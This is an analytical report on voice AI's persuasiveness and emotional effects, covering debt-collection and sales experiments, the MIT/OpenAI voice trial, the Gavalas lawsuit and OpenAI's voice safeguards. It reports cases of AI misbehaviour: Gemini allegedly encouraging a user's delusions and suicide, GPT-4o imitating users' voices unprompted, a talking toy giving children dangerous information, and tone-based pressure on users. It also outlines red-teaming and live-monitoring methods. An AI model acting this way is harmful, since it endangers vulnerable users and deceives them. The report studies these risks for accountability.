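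The AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day. Because of this difference, promises to humans should have led to less same-day repayment, but they led to more.

Borrowers were about as likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI caller as on a human one. Among the calls that lasted longer, nearly all the AI's took around 30 seconds, while the length of human calls varied much more. The human callers could probably deal with unusual problems that the script didn't cover.

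The human callers were also more persistent, making 29 per cent more calls to each borrower on the first day. Choi and colleagues estimate that the shorter time between human calls explains 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap in repayment that day. Differences in how soon callers followed up a promise might explain another 1.4 points, though the evidence for this is weaker. That leaves well over half the gap to be explained by the AI's limited conversation and its status as a machine. The study can't separate these two causes, because every AI caller sounded like a machine and used a script.

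A newer system built on a language model might overcome the first weakness, because it can discuss a borrower's actual problem, without changing the second. The lender upgraded its AI several times in 2021 and 2022, mainly to help it understand speech better. The most successful upgrades raised collections over the first five days by 3 points but did not measurably reduce the long-term harm. The upgraded AI still relied on scripts, so this is only weak evidence that better conversation wouldn't help.

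Choi and colleagues also consider what would happen if people could no longer tell AI callers from humans. People might then assume that every caller was a machine and cooperate less with all of them, including the humans. In that case, an AI would lose the advantage that Luo and colleagues' undisclosed caller had, even if it never said it was an AI.

### Newer voice agents

*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a sales caller that runs on a language model. In blind tests on 22 criteria, it came close to human agents on the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuasion and at answering objections. The tests rated the calls and did not measure sales, and the developers then revised the caller's instructions. The weakness is still surprising, because language models are good at answering objections in text. Having to answer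 quickly and briefly may be part of the problem for a voice agent.

Voice AI has done better at a task that doesn't involve persuasion. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and they made 12 per cent more job offers after AI interviews. In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel report that the AI's interviews were more consistent and that such interviews yielded more information relevant to hiring.

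The success of AI interviewers suggests that talking to a machine doesn't put people off when they have something to gain from the conversation. It doesn't show that a modern voice agent could collect debts as well as a human, because the applicants wanted the job, while the late borrowers wanted to keep their money.

### Calls and written messages

None of these experiments compared an AI's calls with text messages from the same AI. The closest evidence comes from human callers. In *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025), Laudenbach and Siegel found that late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank agent were more likely to settle the debt than those who didn't, and less likely to fall behind again. Agents with likeable voices did better, which supports the idea that a pleasant voice helps. But the borrowers were talking to a person who could listen and respond, so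 the study doesn't isolate the effect of sound.

A written message can also create a sense of obligation. In *A Personal Touch*, Karlan, Morten and Zinman worked with two small lenders that sent text reminders to randomly chosen borrowers. The reminders reliably improved repayment only when they included the loan officer's name, and only among clients whom that officer had served before. These borrowers seem to have responded to a person they knew, even though the reminder was only text. If human callers succeed mainly because people feel obligated to them, giving a text AI a voice may add little unless people think it is human.

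Text AI can also increase sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) includes a field experiment with 44,614 shoppers. Some could ask an AI questions before buying, while others got an automatic reply that no customer service was available. The AI raised sales by 16.3 per cent, according to Tannenbaum's summary in *Selling in the Wild* (2026). Some of that gain may come simply from having questions answered, which a voice assistant could also do.

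Tannenbaum's own trial is a sales-software company's test of its own product, so it is more useful as a lead than as evidence. Tannenbaum reports that a text agent that introduced itself as an AI did about as well as human chat staff: 11.26 per cent of the people who chatted with the agent went on to buy, compared with 11.20 per cent for the staff. Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't contradict the 80 per cent fall in Luo and colleagues' experiment, because website visitors who dislike AI could ignore the chat window and so be left out of the comparison.

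A lender could cheaply run the missing comparison between voice and text by having one AI, identified as an AI in both cases, phone some late borrowers and text others to ask for payment. If about 40 per cent of borrowers paid, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take roughly 4,200 people per group. The Chinese lender had more than 22 million overdue cases in under two years.

### Where the laboratory disagrees

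Questions about trust would not have predicted the debt-collection results. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI debt collectors among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. It found no difference in trust, and participants felt less stigma with AI. But they thought human contact was fairer and more likely to make people reciprocate, which fits the finding that promises to human callers are more binding. Trust may have been the wrong thing to ask about, since a borrower can trust what an AI says about a debt and still feel no obligation to pay.

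Knowing that a speaker is an AI also had a different effect in laboratory experiments than in the sales calls. It did not stop the political phone calls from changing people's views, and it made no difference in Folk and colleagues' experiment. Those participants had agreed to a conversation, while Luo and colleagues' customers had not asked for a sales call and could end it at any time. An AI that identifies itself may lose most of its influence in the first few seconds, when people decide whether to keep listening, and an experiment that recruits people to listen would not measure that loss.

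The results of the robot experiments also seem to conflict, but volunteers who poured juice on someone else's plant at a robot's request lost nothing by doing it. Cormier and colleagues' robot was less effective than a human at getting people to continue tedious work, just as the AI debt collector was less effective than a human at collecting debts. The more people have to give up to comply with a request, the less safe it is to assume that a machine with a voice or a body will get as much compliance as it does in a laboratory.

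## Voice assistants in everyday use: a trial, usage records, surveys and lawsuits

People return to a voice assistant day after day, and the best evidence on whether they come to rely on it emotionally is from a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analyzed data from the 981 who completed the study.

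### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats and one of three kinds of conversation. One group typed to ChatGPT with its default personality. The other two spoke to GPT-4o's voice mode, which was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" for the engaging voice and "formal, composed, and efficient" for the neutral one. Within each format, some people chose their own topics, some got a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for) and some got an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

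Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes. Two of these were emotional dependence, meaning how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. Most people started near the bottom of both scales, with averages out of 5 of 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use.

Fang and colleagues compared final scores, adjusting for earlier scores, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. The table shows how much each voice group differed from the text group.

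| Outcome | Scale | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | −0.040 | −0.034 |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | +0.012 | +0.030 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | −0.074 | −0.114 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | −0.029 | −0.041 |

Voice users were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than text users who used the assistant for the same amount of time. The largest difference, in dependence between users of the engaging voice and text users, was about 0.16 standard deviations, or 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The differences in loneliness were about a third of that size.

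### The trouble with adjusting for time

The format affected how long people spent with ChatGPT. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Suppose the analysis compares a text user and an engaging-voice user who both spent six minutes a day. The text user was unusually keen for a text user, while the engaging-voice user was about average for their group. If keen users become more attached to a chatbot whatever its format, the text user will score higher on dependence because they were keener, not because they used text.

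The adjustment also leaves out one way a voice could do harm. If a voice keeps people talking longer, and longer conversations make them more dependent, that extra dependence is part of the voice's effect, but comparing people who talked for the same amount of time removes it.

Without the adjustment for time spent, most of the engaging voice's advantage over text disappears. People who spent one standard deviation more time with ChatGPT (about 2.7 minutes a day, judging by the published confidence intervals) scored 0.106 points higher on dependence. Engaging-voice users spent 1.8 minutes a day more than text users, two-thirds of a standard deviation, which corresponds to about 0.07 points. Adding this back means they scored only about 0.04 points lower on dependence than text users, instead of 0.114. Their differences on the other three outcomes shrink to roughly 0.01. Random assignment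 supports only this unadjusted comparison, which shows very little effect of the voice in either direction.

The times are also uncertain, because the researchers estimated them from the number of messages and had to use rules of thumb for text. Hearing a reply usually takes longer than reading it, so some of the extra minutes may reflect slower conversation rather than a stronger wish to continue.

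Fang and colleagues report most of the adjusted differences as highly significant, but the standard errors in their tables appear to be less than half the size they should be. With about 327 people in each format and the spread of scores in the tables, the standard error for dependence should be about 0.044, but the table lists 0.020. The degrees of freedom in the table fit 4,905 rows of data, or five per person, which suggests that the analysis counted everyone's final score five times.

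With corrected standard errors, the engaging voice's adjusted advantages in dependence (p ≈ 0.01) and problematic use (p ≈ 0.04) would still be significant, but neither voice's effect on loneliness would be. In a separate analysis of weekly scores that accounted for repeated answers from the same person, the researchers found no significant difference between voice and text on any outcome.

The trial could also have missed an early effect. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, when people had already been using their assigned format. If a voice made people more attached straight away, the researchers would have counted the increase as part of their starting point.

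### Longer use

The neutral voice seemed to do worse the longer people used it. With each extra standard deviation of daily use, the socializing score was 0.035 points lower among text users and 0.090 lower among neutral-voice users. Problematic use was 0.032 points higher with text and 0.060 higher with the neutral voice. At about 11 minutes a day, two standard deviations above average, the model predicts that neutral-voice users will score 0.10 points lower than text users on socializing and 0.03 points higher on problematic use. But with corrected standard errors, neither pattern would be statistically significant.

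*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, says voice modes in general have "worse outcomes with prolonged daily use". The regression supports this only for the neutral voice, and only weakly. Scores were also worse with longer use of the engaging voice, but by almost the same amount as with longer use of text.

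Nobody was assigned to use ChatGPT for longer, so growing isolation may have led people to use it more, rather than the reverse. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that people who socialized less at the start of the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

Eleven minutes a day is also not much. Someone who talks to an AI about money worries every evening could easily spend an hour on it, but the heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes. The trial therefore gives almost no evidence about the people whose reliance on a voice assistant would be most worrying.

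### Differences besides the sound

The text and voice groups' chatbots also had different personalities, and only the voice chatbots had special instructions. A formal chatbot might lead to less socializing than a friendly one even if both used only text.

Automated classifiers judged 47 per cent of ChatGPT's text messages to be empathetic, compared with 43 per cent of its messages in the engaging voice and 29 per cent in the neutral one. They also flagged 14 per cent of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3 per cent of text messages. The researchers suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they had finished their thoughts. GPT-Live, a newer full-duplex model, might do this less often, so the result may not apply to it.

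People who typed revealed more about themselves than people who spoke. This fits Iglesias and Packard's finding that people were less willing to share personal details with a speaking AI. Fang and colleagues also point out that typing is more private in public places. The result also means that an emotional conversation doesn't require an expressive voice. The engaging voice sounded happier than the neutral one, but people expressed their feelings to both about equally.

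The kind of conversation made about as much difference as the format. People given personal prompts ended up 0.032 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.058 points less dependent and 0.030 points lower on problematic use. With corrected standard errors, none of these differences would be significant. The main analysis estimated the effects of format and topic separately and added them together, so it doesn't show whether an engaging voice matters more when people talk about their private lives.

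The researchers randomly assigned everyone in the voice groups either a male-sounding voice, Ember, or a female-sounding one, Sol. In an exploratory analysis, people given a voice of the opposite gender ended up 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. Both differences are larger than any between voice and text. But the researchers examined many characteristics, so the result could easily be a chance finding and deserves another test.

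### What the trial could not compare

On average, people in the trial became slightly less lonely and also socialized less. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes could have been due to holidays or the time of year. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made a better comparison, between people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day and people who played word games, over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users did report a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks. If the chatbot were replacing other people, one would expect that desire to weaken.

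Only 39 per cent of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial were in the final analysis. The nine groups ended up similar in size, so no format or topic lost far more people than the others, but different kinds of people may have left each group.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up analysis of the same 981 people, contains a sign of this. Before the trial began, 31.6 per cent of those in the group with personal prompts said they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, compared with 20.2 per cent of those with impersonal prompts. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. More likely, people who disliked confiding in a machine dropped out of the group that had to do it every day. People who disliked talking aloud to a machine could also have left the voice groups, which would make voice look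 better than it was.

### Whom people want to confide in

Shi and colleagues asked whether a month with ChatGPT changed whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.)

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
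|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice of topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The group with impersonal prompts also used ChatGPT every day, and its preferences hardly changed, so neither the season nor familiarity with the product can explain the shift in the other two groups. Something about the personal conversations probably caused it, though the dropouts make the exact size of the effect uncertain.

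This can happen without a voice. In Shi and colleagues' other experiments, people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience by text, either to an AI or to a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked with a stranger. The AI would compare less well with a friend than with a stranger, and the researchers did not observe whom people turned to later.

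During the month-long trial, people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end. ChatGPT validated feelings in 15 per cent of its text messages, 11 per cent of its messages in the engaging voice and 9 per cent of those in the neutral voice, so text might have more influence than voice if validation caused this preference. However, a chatbot has more chances to validate feelings when a user brings up more problems, and those users may already have been starting to prefer AI.

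Wanting to confide in an AI is not in itself harmful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support, which is broader than OpenAI's definition. It limits "overreliance" to use that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The change in preferences is evidence of reliance in this broad sense. Dependence and problematic use are closer to overreliance, and the trial found no clear harm from voice on those measures.

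### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Records of ordinary ChatGPT use look very different at first. Phang and colleagues ran 25 automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, and most of them flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. Five classifiers covered broad themes such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. The other 20 covered specific emotional cues, such as users seeking comfort, thanking ChatGPT for being a friend or getting upset when it was unavailable, and ChatGPT calling a user "honey".

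In the trial, where people could not choose their format, ChatGPT's replies had more emotional cues in text than in voice, and there was no clear sign that using voice made people express more emotion. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement choose voice.

The same person may also use voice and text for different things. Suppose someone types 50 requests a week about spreadsheets and has five spoken chats, one of which is about a lonely weekend. Emotional cues will appear in 20 per cent of that person's voice conversations and none of the text ones. If ChatGPT had no voice mode, the person might have typed about the weekend instead.

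The older voice mode, which passed a transcript to a text model, triggered slightly more of the classifiers than the newer one, in which GPT-4o heard and produced speech directly. If expressive, responsive speech were the main cause of emotional conversations, the newer mode should have triggered more. The researchers suggest that people weren't yet used to the newer mode.

The classifiers worked from transcripts, so they would have missed sadness audible only in someone's tone. A longer conversation also gives a classifier more chances to find a cue, which could inflate the figures for voice if people talk for longer than they type.

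Phang and colleagues then studied heavy users of the newer voice mode. Users who ranked among its 1,000 most active on any day, by number of messages, joined this group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The researchers compared them with a random sample of the mode's other users. Over three million conversations, the heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

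Even among heavy users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a few people. Of about 6,000 heavy users who mainly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional cues in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. These people would barely affect an average over all users, even if their use were doing them serious harm.

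The researchers also followed those who used ChatGPT on at least 14 days. Emotional cues stayed level or declined for most of them and increased for a minority. This is mildly reassuring, but people joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so some decline was likely anyway. The records also can't show whether ChatGPT or something else in those users' lives caused the increases.

A survey of 4,076 users found only small differences between heavy users and the comparison group. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice would upset them, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The survey may have missed many of the people who used voice most, because it appeared on ChatGPT's website while the newer voice mode was at first available only on phones.

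In the trial, the most common assignment among the tenth of users who spent the most time was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. Because the researchers assigned people at random, this suggests that an engaging voice can turn some people into heavy users. Heavier use is the clearest way voice might increase emotional reliance, but adjusting the results for time spent removes this effect.

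### Enjoyment and perceived risk

In a survey of 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, those who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, a University of Kansas press release from October 2026, describes the survey, which Andrew Chen's team conducted.

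The team found an indirect link between human-likeness and perceived risk, through enjoyment, but no direct link. The indirect link grew stronger as enjoyment increased. Chen attributes this to users judging an assistant by how it makes them feel, because they can't see how it handles their data.

This is plausible, but a survey can't establish it. The researchers used structural equation modeling, which tests whether correlations fit a proposed chain of causes. Other chains may fit the same answers equally well. For example, people who don't worry about security may find it easier to enjoy an assistant, and people who like a product may rate it generously on every question.

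The survey also covered only people who were using a voice assistant, so it would have missed those who had never bought one and those who had given one up because they found it too creepy or risky. It did not compare voice assistants with text assistants or observe what people did about security. Users who perceived less risk were not necessarily disregarding it, since some may have accurately judged the danger to be low.

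*Believing Anthropomorphism* found a similar correlation, but it may not have been causal, since randomly assigning people to hear a voice did not raise their trust. An experiment could test Chen's explanation in the same way, by randomly giving people the same assistant with either a flat or a lively voice and then asking for access to their contacts.

*Assessing How the "Humanness" of Smart Voice Assistants (SVAs) Drives Consumer Satisfaction* (2025) surveyed 449 people. Those who saw an assistant as more human-like tended to be more emotionally invested, and those who were more invested tended to be more satisfied and more likely to intend to buy. This survey has the same limitation, because satisfaction may lead to emotional investment instead of the other way around.

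### The Gavalas lawsuit

Some lawsuits describe far more intense use than any trial has covered. *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot's Alleged Role in Man's Suicide* (Agraz, 2026) reports that Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025. The complaint's claims about what Google's chatbot, Gemini, did are one side's allegations.

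Jonathan Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing and shopping. He then began using Gemini Live, a voice feature that could reportedly detect emotions and respond in a more human-like way. On the first night, he told it, "You're way too real," according to court documents quoted in The Guardian's *Google faces lawsuit after Gemini chatbot allegedly instructed man to kill himself*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports his family's claim that Gemini's tone shifted after he started using the voice feature.

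According to the lawsuit, he spoke to the synthetic voice as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. Fortune (2026) reports that he went to the area in tactical gear in late September. The family alleges that Gemini sent him on dangerous missions and later encouraged him to take his own life. Agraz adds that he believed the AI was trapped in a robotic body, though Gemini had none.

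Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to crisis hotlines several times, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). Even if that is correct, the reminders may not have contradicted what he believed, because a person who thinks an AI is conscious already knows that it is an AI.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that people can't sue over a "hazard" in the words and ideas they exchange with a general-purpose AI, or over editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to respond. It also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court had not yet ruled when MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reported Google's latest filing on the request in mid-July.

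The alleged sequence of events gives some reason to suspect that the voice contributed, but other things changed in the same few weeks. His use became more personal and, according to the complaint, he also upgraded to a more powerful subscription in search of companionship. The chat logs could show whether Gemini's tone changed when he switched to voice, and whether the messages at issue were spoken or written. Even complete logs couldn't show what would have happened if he had only typed.

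Families have made similar claims about other chatbots. According to another article in Fortune (2026), Google and a company the article calls Companion.AI, apparently the chatbot maker Character.AI, settled several lawsuits in January over children's suicides and psychological harm, without admitting liability. A separate lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT intensified a man's delusions before a murder-suicide. Character.AI is best known for text conversations, so if the claims about it are true, chatbots can do this kind of harm without a voice.

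### Companion avatars and talking toys

Companion avatars combine a voice and a face with a personality meant to encourage attachment. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. One, Ani, is a flirtatious anime-style character with an affection score that rises as the user talks to her. If users become attached to Ani, her face and voice may be part of the reason, but the flirting and the score may also contribute, and both would work in text. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some users the same character and score without the animation.

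The main concern with AI toys so far has been what the AI tells children. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, had discussed sexual topics and explained where to find knives and matches. FoloToy suspended sales. The bear ran on an OpenAI language model, which could have given the same answers in text.

The voice and the body still mattered, because they let the toy give those answers to children too young to read or use a chatbot. A parent might also supervise a teddy bear less closely than a phone. PIRG's researchers did the testing themselves, so the results show what Kumma would talk about but not whether a child would believe it or follow its suggestions. The closest evidence on that is the experiment in which children went along with robots' wrong answers.

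## Safeguards built into realtime voice assistants

Companies try to prevent the kinds of harm described in these lawsuits by training their models and checking conversations as they happen. Suppose the saver who talks to an AI about money worries every evening says, "You're the only one I talk to now. I've stopped calling my sister." A safe reply might encourage the saver to phone her, while a riskier one might promise, in a warm voice, that the AI will always be there.

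### From training to ending the call

OpenAI used the same infrastructure for GPT-Live's safety training as for its flagship text models, according to its safety report on GPT-Live. When GPT-Live passes a question to a text model in the background, that model's safety training shapes the answer. GPT-Live would probably answer the saver's remark itself, because the remark doesn't require a web search or difficult reasoning.

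Other software checks what the user and the model say as they talk. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer GPT-Live towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. If the saver mentioned self-harm, the assistant could offer a crisis helpline, which OpenAI says it has adapted for voice.

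These checks have less time to work than they would in text. A text chatbot can hold back a reply until a checker has read all of it, but a voice assistant may be halfway through a sentence when the checker flags a problem. At 150 words a minute, the user hears five words during a two-second check. A turn-based model can generate speech faster than it plays, which gives the checker extra time. GPT-Live has to fit its speech to what the user is doing at that moment, so its checker probably has less time.

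Hanging up on someone who has just confided in an assistant may also make them feel worse, and a false alarm would do this for no benefit. OpenAI's report doesn't cover how often the checks miss something, how often they interrupt by mistake or how long they take.

Emotional reliance is especially hard to catch with software that scans the current conversation for dangerous content, because it can grow out of sentences that are harmless on their own. It may be kind to say "I'm always here for you" once but bad to say it sixty evenings in a row, and the software would probably let it through each time. Protection against reliance therefore depends mainly on the model's training and on monitoring over weeks or months.

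### Safeguards that began with GPT-4o

Several of these safeguards go back to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's 2024 safety report on that model describes some of them in more detail. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices created with actors. It also built a detector that blocks the model's speech if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector caught every meaningful change, and about 4 per cent of its alarms in English were false.

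The detector was meant mainly to prevent fraud and impersonation, but it also limits a possible way to persuade people. Hyun's team found that people trusted speakers who sounded somewhat like them, and an assistant restricted to preset voices can't adjust its timbre to match each user.

OpenAI checked conversations by running its existing text moderation program on transcripts of them. It was stricter about erotic and violent speech than about the same material in text, because it thought hearing such words might be more evocative or harmful than reading them.

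To test whether GPT-4o's safety training worked in speech, OpenAI converted written test prompts into audio. The model avoided unsafe answers 95 per cent of the time in text and 93 per cent in audio. This is good evidence that it had learned to refuse harmful requests in both formats, but the synthetic speech was cleaner than speech in a noisy room. Testers saw anecdotal signs that safety weakened with background noise, echoes and poor-quality audio, and when someone interrupted the model. Interruptions matter more for GPT-Live, because OpenAI designed it to let people interrupt freely.

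OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to guess a speaker's intelligence, personality or politics from their voice, and to hedge its answers about traits such as accent. Its rate of correct responses to such requests rose from 60 to 84 per cent. But this training covers only the model's statements about a speaker. A model could still infer traits from someone's voice and adapt its arguments to them without mentioning it.

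The 2024 report also raised the possibility that users could become emotionally reliant on the model. Some early testers used language that suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and that it would study the subject further. It did not yet have a score for emotional reliance.

### How GPT-Live scored

By July 2026 OpenAI had such a score. OpenAI compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based system that GPT-Live replaced, on two sets of prompts. One set came from recordings of conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI created the other by generating difficult requests from its safety policies and converting them into speech. A perfect score is 1.

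| Category | Real prompts: old model | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
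| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live scored at least as well as the old model in every category except emotional reliance with real prompts. If the scores are the share of responses that passed, failures in that category rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI says the change is not statistically significant but doesn't say how many prompts it used. A change this large would have been significant with more than about 270 prompts, so there were probably fewer. With 200 prompts, for example, the true change in the pass rate could be anything from a 13-point drop to a 1-point rise. The test is therefore too imprecise to establish whether GPT-Live is worse in this category.

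The choice of prompts makes the drop slightly more worrying. OpenAI built each category around cases where the old model's responses were not yet ideal, so a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but different ones, should score better. The same bias makes the large gains in other categories somewhat less impressive.

Performance on emotional reliance improved a great deal on the synthetic prompts. OpenAI says those prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often more ambiguous, with a longer history and persistent attempts to steer the model. The saver's remark about a sister is closer to a real conversation. OpenAI adds that failures on real prompts can be subtler and less severe.

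Free ChatGPT users get a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini. It scored 0.78 for emotional reliance on real prompts, the same as its predecessor, and 0.89 on synthetic ones. On real prompts, emotional reliance was the lowest-scoring category for both new models.

GPT-Live scored 0.82 on the test, but how often it mishandles real emotional conversations depends on how many are as hard as those in the test. Suppose 10,000 conversations involve some risk of emotional reliance, and the model fails in 18 per cent of those as hard as the test and 1 per cent of the rest. If 500 are that hard, it will fail in about 185, or 1.9 per cent. If 5,000 are that hard, it will fail in 950, or 9.5 per cent. The test score would be the same in both cases. To find the real rate, OpenAI would need to grade a random sample of conversations or know how common the hard ones are.

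### Red-teaming, teenagers and monitoring

OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to make GPT-Live misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. They started before the model had any safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. They tried childlike voices, impersonation, scams, manipulation and distorted audio, among other things. The live checks were turned off during these tests, which shows whether the training holds up without them. OpenAI prioritized fixing problems with sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It says later rounds confirmed that the fixes were robust, but it published no figures.

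OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers. Parents can turn voice off, and those who have linked their account to their child's may get an alert about signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. A teenager who spent every evening talking to the assistant but showed no such signs might not trigger an alert.

OpenAI also said at launch that it was introducing longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance, which could detect a gradual change that no single conversation reveals. But if reliance rises among GPT-Live's users, monitoring alone won't show whether the voice caused the increase or attracted people who already wanted emotional conversations.

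### What a transcript leaves out

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, it graded only the words of the model's replies, except in tests where the sound mattered, such as voice imitation. In its report on GPT-Live, OpenAI doesn't say whether graders listened to the replies or read them. For prompts from real users, OpenAI transcribed the recordings before generating a response, so GPT-Live may not have received the users' tone of voice.

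A transcript can fail to show pressure applied through tone or timing. If the saver hesitates and the assistant says "It's your decision, of course" in a neutral tone, the saver is free to say no. If it says the same words after a pause and with audible disappointment, refusing could feel rude. The assistant can also apply pressure by talking whenever the saver begins to object.

Transcripts still show false claims, flattery, threats and promises of constant companionship. The text experiments also suggest that much of AI's persuasiveness comes from the facts it supplies, which a grader can read. Grading transcripts may therefore cover most of what makes a voice assistant persuasive while missing what the voice adds.

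Having another AI listen to the replies might not solve this, because the open models Koduru and colleagues tested described tone poorly. Human listeners could grade a few thousand clips, but they would be judging how a voice sounds, not how it affects people. Measuring persuasion requires an experiment on people. OpenAI ran one on GPT-4o's voice in 2024, but its report on GPT-Live doesn't include one.

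### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Under its first Preparedness Framework, its policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. If a model reached the "high" level in any category, OpenAI would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk to medium. A model's persuasiveness could therefore, in principle, delay its release, although GPT-4o's voice never came close to that level.

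In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

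OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where AI content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

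Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the big change that was "definitely not okay". OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of less established risks that need more research. Mowshowitz had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first framework and thought other companies should have included it too.

The decision is defensible under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A voice that persuades a few more people in a hundred to open a savings account falls far below the threshold. Propaganda existed long before AI, and the effects of GPT-4o's political conversations had almost vanished after a week. Persuasion might contribute to a disaster by influencing an election or a war, but tracing the damage to one model would be very hard.

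Lesser harms still deserve testing, though, and OpenAI had shown that it could measure persuasion. Its limits on campaigning also don't cover most commercial uses of a persuasive voice. OpenAI says that since September 2026, outside developers have been able to build GPT-Live into their own products, including phone agents, and set its tone, pace and style with written instructions. They can also apply for custom voices. Its announcement doesn't describe any test of how those choices affect callers, though OpenAI's general usage policies still apply.

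OpenAI has since brought manipulation back into its published risk policies in a different form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, includes "harmful manipulation", such as election interference and coordinated influence campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

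That makes sense for influence campaigns, which may involve many accounts sending similar messages, but less sense for the effect of a voice. Records of sales calls could show that many customers agreed to buy, but not how many would have agreed if the same AI had written to them or spoken less warmly.

### What Google and xAI publish

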